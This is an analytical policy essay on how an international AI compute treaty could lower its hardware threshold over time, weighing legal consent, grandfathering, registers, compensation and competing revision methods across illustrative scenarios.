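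As a stronger check, American and Chinese scientists could repeat the tests separately inside a monitored facility. If both teams found a fourfold gain, neither government could easily claim that the other had made it up. These tests could measure the gain from a method that inspectors had found, but not from one that a cheat had kept hidden.

### Consent to decisions nobody has made yet

Governments also dislike being bound by decisions they haven't seen. A legislature that approves a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents knows roughly whom it will affect. If a foreign official can later lower the number to 1, the legislature has agreed to rules that could affect many more people. Abashidze's *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions* examines this tension in shipping law, where amendments bind any state that doesn't explicitly reject them in time.

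The problem is worst for countries outside the MIRI draft's Executive Council. The United States and China would each have a veto, but a country such as France or India could only make recommendations. Its laboratories would have to follow every revision, and its only sure way to refuse would be to leave the treaty. Leaving takes 12 months and requires the country to give up its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Adding such countries to the Council would give them a say, but each would also get a veto, which would make revision harder.

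National courts can be another obstacle. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an American appeals court ruled that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties about exemptions for a pesticide were political commitments that American courts could not enforce as law. It ruled this way partly because treating the decisions as law could have let an international body legislate for the United States. The case did not concern the Protocol's formal adjustments, which are binding under its text. The ruling still suggests that a treaty should state exactly which later decisions bind its parties, and that Congress should pass a law in advance requiring an American agency to apply them.

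Limiting the technical body's power would make consent easier to give. The treaty could let the body set any threshold between 4 and 16 H100-equivalents, but lower it by no more than half at a time. The Council would decide on any threshold outside that range. Legislatures would then know the strictest rule they were accepting and could prepare for it. If training methods improved 3× a year, however, the threshold would need to fall below 4 after about 15 months, and the United States and China would then have to agree on every change again.

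## What happens to hardware that people already own?

Lowering the hardware threshold extends the treaty to machines that weren't covered when people bought them. When the treaty first takes effect, most of the chips it covers belong to large companies, which have lawyers, security staff and buildings that inspectors can easily find. Lowering the threshold later adds university departments, hospitals and small firms that own one or two servers. These owners are more numerous, have less money to spend on compliance, and are much easier for inspectors to overlook.

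Scher and colleagues assume that the sizes of AI clusters follow a Pareto distribution, in which small clusters greatly outnumber large ones. In a simple version of this distribution, halving the threshold doubles the number of clusters above it. Cutting the threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to 8 would then double the number of clusters the treaty covers, but increase the number of chips covered by less than a tenth. The real counts would change less smoothly as the threshold fell, because manufacturers usually sell these chips in servers of eight.

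### Halving the threshold from 16 to 8

The commentary on the MIRI draft suggests that the parties might lower the threshold to 8 H100-equivalents. The treaty would then cover an owner with two eight-chip H100 servers, but an owner with one such server would stay exempt because it has exactly 8.

Halving the memory limit, from 1,280 gigabytes to 640, would make the cut much broader. By NVIDIA's figures, an eight-chip H200 server is no faster than an H100 server but has 1,128 gigabytes, which is under the original limit and far over the new one. The table applies both limits to some common machines. The figures for Huawei's Ascend chips are approximate.

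| Hardware | Speed in H100-equivalents | Memory | Covered at 16? | Covered at 8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One server, 8 H100s | 8 | 640 GB | No | No |
| Two servers, 16 H100s | 16 | 1,280 GB | No | Yes |
| One server, 8 H100 NVLs | 6.8 | 752 GB | No | Yes |
| One server, 8 H200s | 8 | 1,128 GB | No | Yes |
| One server, 8 H20s | 1.2 | 768 GB | No | Yes |
| One server, 8 Ascend 910Bs | about 3 | 512 GB | No | No |
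| One server, 8 Ascend 910Cs | about 6 | 1,024 GB | No | Yes |

The H100 NVL is a slower version of the H100 with more memory. The cut would cover eight H20s, the chips that NVIDIA designed for China, even though together they are barely faster than one H100. When MIRI suggested 8 in 2025, it had not yet added the memory limit, and the cut would not have covered any single server in the table.

The parties could lower the speed limit to 8 and keep the memory limit at 1,280 gigabytes, which would spare the H200 server. But the small sites that worried MIRI when it added the memory limit would keep all their memory.

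A halved memory limit would also affect what people can run. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek released it in an 8-bit format, which uses one byte per parameter, so the model needs at least 671 gigabytes of memory in that format. Anyone who holds the whole model in the memory of AI chips would be over the limit of 640 gigabytes, whichever chips they use. Compressing the parameters to 4 bits each would shrink the model to about 336 gigabytes but might reduce its quality.

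### Who owns one or two servers

Nobody has published a count of small clusters. NVIDIA says thousands of customers in nearly every industry use its DGX systems, which include eight-chip H100 and H200 servers, but it doesn't say how many of those customers own only one or two.

The best evidence on small owners comes from China, where many institutions bought their own hardware after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025) reports that 48 of the country's top 100 hospitals had deployed DeepSeek models. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (2026) lists Peking Union Medical College Hospital and Peking University First Hospital among those that run the full 671-billion-parameter version on site. Both hospitals would be covered if the threshold were cut to 8, unless they compress the model or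 keep part of it in ordinary memory.

The halved limit would cover some university laboratories and exempt others. A professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertises that his laboratory owns eight H200s, which would be covered. Researchers at several other Chinese institutions used four H200s to train a model that recognises AI-generated images. Four H200s have 564 gigabytes of memory and would stay exempt, but a fifth would put their owner over the limit.

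Fortune (2025) reported that smaller firms in healthcare and education have bought AI servers too. ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, a newsletter translation of Chinese writing on AI, quotes a think tank's boast that 72 provincial and city governments had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March 2025. These governments and state-owned companies often buy an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model already installed. But Finadium's *ChinAI*, a summary of the same translation, adds that the version with the full model sells poorly and buyers prefer cheaper machines with smaller models. Many of these cheaper machines would stay under 640 gigabytes, so the number of organisations using DeepSeek overstates how many a cut in the threshold would affect.

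### Buying early

People often buy more of a product when they expect a ban, especially if the ban will exempt what they already own. The 1994 US ban on certain semi-automatic guns exempted those that people already owned. Jeffrey Roth and Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the US Justice Department in 1999, found that prices of the affected guns rose by 50% or more while Congress debated the law. Manufacturers responded by increasing production in 1994 by more than a normal year's supply. After the ban took effect, prices fell almost to their earlier level because so many exempt guns were available.

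The evidence on AI chips is less clear. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of NVIDIA chips, partly because they feared new American export controls. About $1 billion was for delivery that year and the rest for 2024. The United States issued stricter controls in October, before most of the chips were due. Demand for AI was also booming in 2023, so the companies might have ordered many of these chips anyway.

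A surge in chip demand is not always stockpiling. Demand for the H20 surged in early 2025, while American officials were considering restrictions on the chip. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #DeepSeek* describes how the Chinese server maker H3C was promised H20s that then went to other buyers at higher prices. But Fortune's sources attributed the rush mainly to DeepSeek's popularity rather than to fear of regulation.

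Early buying under a treaty would depend on whether the new rule exempted older hardware. If it did, a laboratory with one H100 server would have a strong reason to buy a second before the threshold fell from 16 to 8, since it could keep both indefinitely. Without an exemption, the second server would be free of treaty duties only until the threshold fell.

Governments have prevented last-minute buying by acting without notice. On 21 March 2019, six days after the Christchurch mosque shootings, New Zealand's government announced a ban on most semi-automatic guns and restricted their sale from that afternoon. Canada, by contrast, announced in May 2022 a freeze on handgun sales that would take effect only in October. Buyers rushed to the shops, and in August the government banned most handgun imports to limit the surge. A treaty could freeze sales to anyone whose holdings would exceed a proposed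 threshold, starting on the day of the proposal. The MIRI draft requires the technical body to track new chips, so the body would know about most such sales.

### Splitting, hiding and lobbying

If the threshold were lowered to 8 H100s, an owner with two H100 servers, 16 chips in all, could avoid it by moving one server to another building, as long as the two did not work together. The MIRI draft forbids breaking up or concealing clusters to evade the treaty, but that wording concerns clusters the treaty already covers. A set of 16 H100s is not covered until the lower threshold takes effect, so the owner could argue that the move was legal. A hospital with two sites might have a good reason for such a move. Negotiators could prevent this by applying the new threshold to what each owner held on the day it was proposed, even if the chips were later moved.

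Selling the second server is harder to object to, because the seller then has less computing power. But the server would still exist, and its new owner would have no duties either. If sixteen-chip clusters became pairs of eight-chip clusters with different owners, the amount of undeclared hardware would stay the same. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) deliberately makes the pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, splitting clusters would do little to stop owners who wanted to cooperate secretly.

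Hiding a server is worthwhile for an owner who cares only about money if

chance of discovery × penalty < cost of complying

Suppose moving two servers and renting space for them costs $50,000. If hidden servers had a 5% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $1 million to deter owners from hiding them, which is twice what 16 H100s cost in 2025. With a 50% chance, $100,000 would be enough. Most universities and hospitals would obey the law anyway, but they aren't the most important owners to find.

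Legitimate owners are more likely to lobby. A university that must send its servers to somebody else's building, or a hospital worried about its patients' records, will get more sympathy than a chipmaker complaining about lost sales. Existing owners may also support a lower threshold if it exempts them, because newcomers would then bear most of the burden.

### Finding sixteen chips

Lowering the threshold would require inspectors to look for clusters even smaller than those they already struggle to find. According to NVIDIA, an eight-chip H200 server draws at most about 10.2 kilowatts, similar to an electric car charging at home, so two servers draw up to about 20. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The smallest sites it missed had a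 capacity of half a megawatt, about 25 times what two servers need.

Electricity bills are not much better for finding these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. Millions of ordinary businesses also use that much, so a bill that size doesn't reveal a data centre, and two H100 servers use only a fifth of it.

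Scher and colleagues' timetable for registering clusters allows more time for smaller ones, which are harder to find. Governments would find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100, while finding those between 16 and 100 would take until the second year. For single chips, the entry is "Never". Scher and colleagues consider compulsory reporting, payments to owners, sting operations and monitoring of the black market the most useful methods for finding the smallest covered clusters inside a country. They rate sales records and inspections as only somewhat useful at that size.

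A cluster of 99 H100s needs about 118 days to reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP. If its owner did not report it and inspectors took two years to find it, the owner could complete six runs of that size.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if a treaty controls all new chips, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty takes effect. That holds only while the threshold stays the same. Lowering it would require another search for smaller clusters. Clusters of 8 to 16 chips, for example, would have been legal during the first search, so nobody would have had a reason to record them.

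### How a cut divides the parties

A lower threshold affects countries differently because they own different hardware. NVIDIA shipped about a million H20 chips in 2024, according to Fortune. Most of them probably went to large companies, whose data centres the treaty would cover anyway. But the eight-chip H20 servers in Chinese offices and hospitals would exceed the memory limit if it were halved, even though they are slow. If the threshold were cut to the equivalent of 8 H100s, a limit on speed alone would let a Chinese owner keep 53 H20s, while the memory limit would allow only six. American negotiators would see the lack of a memory limit as a loophole, but Chinese negotiators might think the limit was aimed at the hardware that American export controls had left them.

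Huawei's chips complicate the bargaining further. TrendForce's *Decoding Huawei’s DeepSeek All-in-One Machine* (2025) describes machines that use the Ascend 910B and the newer 910C. By the approximate figures in the table, a threshold of 8 would exempt eight 910Bs but not eight 910Cs. China might accept a cut to the threshold more readily while most of its small owners still had the 910B.

Each government would also wonder why the other wanted the cut. China might suspect the United States of trying to hold back Chinese universities or of wanting access to more buildings. The United States might suspect that China supported a lower threshold because it did not intend to enforce it on its own small owners. Smuggling makes this suspicion worse. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally. Even the lower figure would fill 12,500 eight-chip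 servers that lack reliable sales records.

Inspections of small sites can be more intrusive than those of large ones, because a small cluster often shares a building with other work. Harack and colleagues regard the conflict between transparency and security as the central political challenge for some AI agreements, since showing compliance may also expose secrets. The Chinese military's PLA General Hospital runs DeepSeek-R1 on Huawei hardware and requires the data to stay inside the hospital. If the treaty lowered its threshold and the hospital's machines exceeded it, China would have to admit inspectors or move the machines out.

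Lowering the threshold also creates unintended violations. A university department that missed the announcement would now have an illegal cluster, and foreign inspectors who found it could not easily tell an oversight from a secret project. This could lead to accusations between governments. To avoid that, the parties could agree to treat small clusters found in the first year as late declarations, unless there was evidence of banned training.

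### Exempting old hardware

Grandfathering means exempting hardware that people acquired before the rule changed. It avoids most disputes with owners and is common in environmental law. The US Clean Air Act, for example, imposed stricter standards on new power plants than on existing ones, partly because old plants were expected to close eventually.

*Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006), a review by the economist Robert Stavins, explains that such rules make new equipment more expensive than old equipment, so owners keep the old equipment longer. Pollution can then be higher for some time than under a uniform rule. Howard Gruenspecht had similarly argued in 1982 that strict emission standards raise the price of new cars, so drivers keep older, dirtier ones. Existing companies often favour exemptions for old equipment, which protect them from new competitors.

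An exempt cluster would become more valuable under a treaty because its owner could train models without inspectors, while someone who bought the same number of new chips could not. The owner would therefore repair the cluster instead of replacing it. American power companies did this with old coal plants and spent decades in court over whether their repairs were routine maintenance or upgrades that ended the plants' exemption.

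Grandfathering might still work if chips wore out quickly, but they seem to last for years. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of servers over five or six years. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models (2024) lists roughly 200 interruptions from faults in the chips or their memory during 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s. That is equivalent to faults in about 8% of the chips a year. The rate of permanent loss is probably lower, because technicians can fix some faults and few small owners run their chips as hard as Meta did.

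The table covers an exempt cluster of sixteen H100s, assuming that 8% of the chips are lost each year. It shows how long the chips that still work would need to train a model that took the whole cluster two years to train when the treaty was signed.

| Years since signing | H100s still working | Training time if methods improve 3× a year | Training time if they improve 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
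| 0 | 16 | 731 days | 731 days |
| 1 | 14.7 | 265 days | 722 days |
| 2 | 13.5 | 96 days | 714 days |
| 3 | 12.5 | 35 days | 705 days |
| 5 | 10.5 | 5 days | 689 days |

If algorithms improve 3× a year, grandfathering existing clusters defeats the purpose of lowering the threshold, because better algorithms make a cluster more dangerous far faster than hardware failures shrink it. If research restrictions held the improvement to 10% a year, failures would almost cancel it out and the exemption would do little harm, but there would also be little reason to lower the threshold.

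A narrower exemption would be safer. The treaty could let owners keep old clusters where they are but still require them to declare the chips and accept monitoring. It could also forbid repairs with new chips and end the exemption when the owner sells the cluster or, at the latest, on a fixed date.

### Registering chips in advance

A treaty could require everyone with more than, say, 2 H100-equivalents to register from the first day, but require chips to be moved and monitored only at 16 or more. If that second threshold later fell to 8, governments would already know whom to contact. They would not need a second search to find registered clusters, and the owners would have almost no chance of hiding them.

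Without a register, a government may be unable to tell what share of banned items a buyback has covered. New Zealand had no complete record of ordinary guns when it banned most semi-automatic ones in 2019. Owners handed in or modified about 60,000, but estimates of how many existed ranged from roughly 55,000 to 240,000. The buyback may have covered nearly all of the banned guns or only a quarter of them.

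People may refuse to register if they expect the government to use the list against them later. In 2013, New York State let owners keep their "assault weapons" if they registered them. Owners had registered about 44,000 by 2015, while the gun industry's trade association estimated the state had around a million. The association opposed the law, so its estimate may be high, but compliance was clearly poor.

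AI chips should be easier to register than guns because few companies make them and most were made recently. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Scher and colleagues propose that governments collect several years of sales records from chipmakers and server manufacturers, and they expect data on academic purchases to be easy to get. These records get harder to use as owners resell their chips, so the best time to compile a register is when the treaty is signed, before smaller owners have a reason to hide their chips.

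The MIRI draft has no such register, because Scher and colleagues expect few loose chips to remain outside the collected clusters. That reasoning doesn't cover a planned cut in the threshold, which would apply to complete servers that the first collection left alone.

A shared register would also tell each government where the other's small laboratories were. To avoid this, each could keep its own list and give the other only a code for each entry, computed from the entry and a secret number. If the threshold fell, each government would reveal its newly covered entries, and the other could check them against the codes. The codes would expose later changes to the list, but not hardware that a government had left out from the start.

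### Grace periods

Owners need time to comply, especially if they have to move their machines. If owners newly covered by a lower threshold had the same 120 days as in the MIRI draft's first collection, one with sixteen H100s could perform about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP before the deadline, a sixth of the compute needed for a banned run. Training methods that improve 3× a year would improve by a factor of 1.4 in those four months. With a two-year grace period, the same owner could complete a banned run.

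Separate deadlines for declaring hardware and moving it would reduce the risk. Owners can fill in a declaration within days, and inspectors could then install cameras and devices that limit network traffic while the owners arranged a move. A hospital might reasonably get a year to transfer its patient systems if inspectors could watch the chips in the meantime. Scher and colleagues note that governments may first have to expand the monitored facilities, which would also affect the deadline for moving.

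### Paying owners

Compensating owners reduces their opposition to the treaty and their incentive to hide chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy the chips, or let owners keep them in monitored facilities and offer benefits such as subsidised electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a lower price and destroy them, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

In the United States, the government might have to pay owners, because the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court ruled in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that this applies to movable goods, in that case raisins, as well as to land. But when the government only restricts how people use their property, courts usually weigh the owner's losses against other factors and often require no payment.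 An order to move a server to another building, while the owner keeps the title and uses it remotely, falls somewhere between seizing property and restricting its use.

After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, Australia's national and state governments banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and bought about 650,000 guns from their owners for roughly A$300 million. A temporary increase in a health levy on income funded the programme. Owners faced penalties for keeping banned guns, so the programme is weak evidence of how many would have sold voluntarily. Many Australians later bought guns that were still legal, and by about 2012 imports had brought the number of guns in the country back to roughly its level before the ban.

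At 2025 prices, buying sixteen H100s from each of 1,000 owners would cost about $500 million. That cost would fall as the chips aged, but the government would have trouble deciding what to offer. Owners would feel cheated by an offer far below what they had paid, while an offer above the market price would encourage people to buy chips just to sell them to the government. Paying the market price, and only for chips that people owned before the proposal, would avoid the second problem. Payment would not persuade someone who wants the chips for secret training, so a buyback would mostly bring in the clusters that posed the least danger.

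### Using the machines remotely

Scher and colleagues don't think it would be too burdensome for owners to use their chips over a network after a move, because many companies already rent computers in distant data centres. They are probably right about a laboratory that trains small models on public data.

Hospitals often bought their own servers to avoid sending data elsewhere. *The advantage of DeepSeek in local deployment technology* (Chang, Xu and Wei, 2025), a letter to a surgical journal from three neurosurgeons at Peking Union Medical College Hospital, describes data privacy as one of the main obstacles to using language models in medicine and discusses on-site systems as an answer. The MIRI draft lets the technical body make exceptions for medical technology, but these apply to training runs, not to where a hospital keeps its chips.

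Inspectors could monitor such machines on site instead. But with hundreds or thousands of small owners, this would conflict with the draft's rule against governments keeping AI chips in more places than can feasibly be monitored. Inspectors could visit less often if the chips reported on their own use. Scher and colleagues think secure reporting mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and that adding them to existing chips could then take another one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

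## Which method copes best when forecasts are wrong?

An expert body copes best with technical surprises, as long as the major parties let it act. If a government refuses every change, a fixed schedule works best. Tying the limit to the speed of the best chip works badly in almost every case.

To compare the methods, suppose a treaty starts from the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents and runs for three years in each of these futures:

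- Progress as expected: training methods improve 3× a year.
- Sudden discovery: methods improve 3× a year, and late in the first year a single invention makes training another 7× as efficient within a few months.
- Slow progress: research restrictions work, and methods improve only 1.2× a year.
- New number format: methods improve 3× a year, and during the first year chipmakers adopt a format that triples the advertised speed of new chips but barely helps training.
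- Refusal: methods improve 3× a year, and either the United States or China blocks every change it can.

These cases are illustrations, not forecasts, and nobody knows how likely each one is.

The schedule halves the limit every year, and no single government can stop it. The chip index multiplies 16 by the growth in the best chip's speed since signing. That speed doubles every two years, except under slow progress, where the restrictions also stop new chip designs. The expert body chooses the limit that would have been right six months earlier, because it needs time to gather evidence and decide. The table has no column for an index based on training efficiency. If that index used figures that were also six months old, it would give the same numbers as the expert body in every case except refusal, where its limit would keep falling as it does under expected progress.

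The limit needed to hold capability constant is 16 divided by the total efficiency gain. After three years at 3× a year, the gain is 27×, so the limit should be 16 / 27 ≈ 0.59. The schedule sets the limit at 2 by then, which is 3.4× too high. A cheat could therefore train a given model 3.4× as fast as at signing. A limit that is too low covers more owners than the treaty's purpose requires. Each cell gives the limit just after the first, second and third anniversaries, then the error after the third.

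| Case | Limit needed | Fixed schedule | Chip index | Expert body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress as expected | 5.3, 1.8, 0.6 | 8, 4, 2 (3.4× too high) | 23, 32, 45 (76× too high) | 9.2, 3.1, 1.0 (1.7× too high) |
| Sudden discovery | 0.8, 0.3, 0.08 | 8, 4, 2 (24× too high) | 23, 32, 45 (530× too high) | 9.2, 0.4, 0.15 (1.7× too high) |
| Slow progress | 13.3, 11.1, 9.3 | 8, 4, 2 (4.6× too low) | 16, 16, 16 (1.7× too high) | 14.6, 12.2, 10.1 (1.1× too high) |
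| New number format | 5.3, 1.8, 0.6 | 8, 4, 2 (3.4× too high) | 68, 96, 136 (230× too high) | 9.2, 3.1, 1.0 (1.7× too high) |
| Refusal | 5.3, 1.8, 0.6 | 8, 4, 2 (3.4× too high) | 23, 32, 45 (76× too high) | 16, 16, 16 (27× too high) |

### How the errors grow

The schedule's error compounds every year, while the expert body's error depends only on how late its evidence is. Under expected progress, the schedule's threshold is 1.5× too high after one year, which is closer than the body's 1.7×. If the body took a year to act, as the Montreal Protocol's parties do, its error would be 3×, and the schedule would be closer after both one year and two.

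Negotiators could write a steeper schedule that divides the limit by three each year. The limit would be exactly right if progress matched expectations, but 16× too low after three years of slow progress.

The sudden discovery also makes the expert body's limit too high, but only temporarily. On the first anniversary the limit is 12× too high, and a cluster at that limit could train a model in 60 days that would have taken two years at signing. The body has corrected its limit by the second anniversary, but the schedule never catches up, and after three years a cluster at the schedule's limit could train the same model in a month. This case may be too harsh, since the historical average of 3× a year already includes past leaps such as the transformer.

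The new number format mainly affects the chip index, under which an owner of old H100s can keep 136 of them. Measuring speed in Total Processing Performance (TPP) would reduce the effect. If the new format used half as many bits, tripling the advertised speed would multiply TPP by only 1.5, and the index would reach 68. The other two methods avoid the problem only if the treaty counts chips by their 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent by either 16-bit speed or TPP, so negotiators would have to pick one.

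The expert body's results also depend on the generous assumption that it always knows how efficient training was six months earlier. Suppose training efficiency actually improves 3× a year, but the body's estimate is at one end of the range that Ho and colleagues found. If it estimates 1.8×, its limit after three years is 6.2× too high, which is worse than the schedule. If it estimates 5.3×, its limit is 2.4× too low.

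### Which errors matter most

A limit that is too low imposes needless duties on laboratories and hospitals until the parties raise it. If the limit is too high, somebody may train a dangerous model, and lowering the limit afterwards would not remove that model. *The Closing Window* argues that nobody may be able to verify that a developer has deleted every copy. Ordinary training already spreads copies across many chips, and the best open models take up only about a terabyte. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake.

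If MIRI is right about the danger, a treaty should tolerate a larger error when a threshold is too low than when it is too high. Still, the threshold shouldn't be so low that owners see no point in the rules, because they would then have more reason to hide their hardware.

The schedule is too strict only if progress is slow, and slow progress depends on restrictions that may not work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculated what share of past inventions developers could have made under various caps on hardware or operations. It concluded that such caps alone probably would not slow progress dramatically. But inventions have been using more hardware over time. If that trend continues, the typical one will need about 1,000 H100s by 2028, and a cap at that level might then have more effect. For now, a treaty that depends on slow progress needs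 to restrict research directly.

If the restrictions did work, forecasting would become easier. MIRI suggests that once progress in algorithms and data had effectively stopped, people might be able to predict reliably what a given amount of computation can produce. The parties could then safely write a gentler schedule, but they would not know at signing whether the restrictions would work.

### What researchers have tested

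No published study seems to have tested schedules, indices and expert revision on the same cases. Kumar and Manning came closest by running their forecast 1,000 times for both fixed and relative training thresholds. But they counted the models covered, which doesn't show whether a threshold keeps a given ability out of reach.

Treaty proposals tend to say that thresholds must change without specifying how. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a survey of these proposals, cites Miotti and Wasil's draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), as an example. Under that draft, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also recommends yearly reviews. But if every change needed both major parties' consent, the limit would stay at 16 in the refusal case,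 even with yearly meetings.

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared give no threshold, because they deal with verification rather than a complete agreement.

Economic theory gives some support to limits that change with the evidence. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator and a company that is developing a risky technology. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may bear too little of the harm or collect too much of the gain. Both parties learn about the technology by scaling it up and by waiting.

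Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows or wants, by capping how far the company may scale in each period and revising the cap as the regulator learns. Any other rule with the same guarantee could give the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about quotas that tighten or loosen with the regulator's beliefs.

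These results don't transfer easily to a treaty. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has a single regulator, so nobody can veto a revision. The company in the model also cannot secretly exceed the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can scale the technology back down, so their cap never falls, but a hardware threshold has to fall whenever training methods improve.

### Combining the methods

Several combinations of methods do better than any one alone. One is an adjustable schedule, which halves the limit every year unless the expert body chooses another value. The body could set the new limit anywhere from a quarter of the previous limit to no reduction at all, but the United States and China would both have to consent.

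Another method is a bounded efficiency index. It would follow measured training efficiency, using figures six months old, but would never rise above 16, fall below 2 or drop by more than half in a year.

Under a joint-objection rule, the expert body's proposals would take effect unless both the United States and China objected. The table shows the factor by which each design's limit would be too high after three years.

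| Design | Progress as expected | Sudden discovery | Slow progress | New number format | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustable schedule | 1.7× | 6.8× | 1.1× | 1.7× | 3.4× |
| Efficiency index with bounds | 3.9× | 27× | 1.1× | 3.9× | 3.9× |
| Joint-objection rule | 1.7× | 1.7× | 1.1× | 1.7× | 1.7× |

### A schedule that experts can adjust

The adjustable schedule makes much smaller errors than the plain schedule after a sudden discovery or when progress is slow. It also limits the damage a government can do by refusing adjustments, because if that government blocks every one, the limit still halves as usual instead of staying frozen.

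The drawback is that owners would know at signing only that the limit three years later would be between 0.25 and 16 H100-equivalents. A limit of 0.25 would cover a single gaming card, and many legislatures would object to that. The treaty could set a floor of 2 H100-equivalents, but then the error would go back to 3.4× under expected progress and 24× after a sudden discovery.

A government could also misuse its veto if progress turned out to be slow. It could refuse to let the experts delay the halving, which would lower the limit to 2 (4.6× too low), and demand something in return for agreeing to the delay.

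Publishing a reference figure would make the experts' choices easier to check. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes this for AI systems that companies use internally. Its model is Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Bank supervisors use a public measure of how far lending has outgrown the economy when deciding how much extra capital banks must hold. They may depart from the measure but must address it publicly. Mehta would make similar use of an index of AI capability growth. Past data would set the normal level of safeguards, and a bad result on a test agreed in advance could tighten them at once. The paper outlines exercises for testing the system but reports no results.

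*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests a method that could supply the reference figure for a treaty. An expert panel would adjust the threshold when a model reached a set level of performance with less computation than the previous best. The paper calls for a substantial safety margin because current tests are imprecise, and it leaves the choice of tests to further research.

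Developers might also train their models to do well on the chosen tests. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests keeping some of the tests private for this reason. Its tentative proposal is for American companies rather than a treaty. The government would set the minimum shares of computing power that companies must devote to serving customers and to openly published safety work, and would adjust those shares as measured capabilities changed.

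### An index with limits

Bounds do little to improve a chip index, because one with an upper limit of 16 would stay at 16 while chips got faster. Bounds work much better for an efficiency index, which falls almost as fast as the schedule when methods improve quickly and hardly falls when they improve slowly. The index therefore corrects the schedule's excessive strictness when progress is slow, without a vote. It also keeps adjusting if one government refuses every change, although that government could still dispute the measurements.

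Limiting the yearly drop also makes measurement disputes matter much less. With the bounds, an estimate of 3× a year gives limits of 9.2, 4.6 and 2.3, and an estimate of 60× gives 8, 4 and 2. Statisticians would mainly need to establish whether methods were improving faster or slower than 2× a year.

Owners would know that the limit could never fall by more than half in a year. But the same bound prevents the index from responding to a real leap, so its limit ends up 27× too high after a sudden discovery.

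### Emergency orders that last

Emergency powers could deal with such a leap, but under the MIRI draft, the Director-General's emergency order lapses after 30 days if either government withholds approval. In the discovery case, a cluster at the old limit needs 60 days to train the model, so its owner could wait for the order to lapse and then start. If the order lasted until both governments voted to end it, neither could restore the old limit alone.

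That would give one official a great deal of power. The Director-General could bring gaming computers under the treaty because of a mistaken report. Since the Council's decisions require consensus, a single government could then keep them there and also block the Council from recalling the Director-General. It would be safer to bar emergency orders from cutting the limit below a quarter of its previous value, and to end each order after a year unless the Director-General presented new evidence.

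### Requiring both parties to object

The joint-objection rule has the smallest errors in the table and solves the refusal problem directly. But it is the hardest for governments to accept, because each might have to enforce a limit it had voted against. The MIRI draft would need an amendment to allow the rule, because the Council can delegate powers to the technical body only subject to each member's veto.

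The World Trade Organization has used a similar rule for trade disputes since 1995. A ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it. But each member kept a veto over appointments to the appeals body. The United States blocked appointments, and by December 2019 the body had too few judges to hear new appeals.

The same thing could happen under the MIRI draft, which requires consensus to appoint the Director-General. A government that could no longer veto a lower limit could instead keep the post empty by blocking appointments. To prevent this, the treaty could keep the previous Director-General in office until both governments agreed on a successor, and lower the limit on a schedule whenever the technical body could not act.
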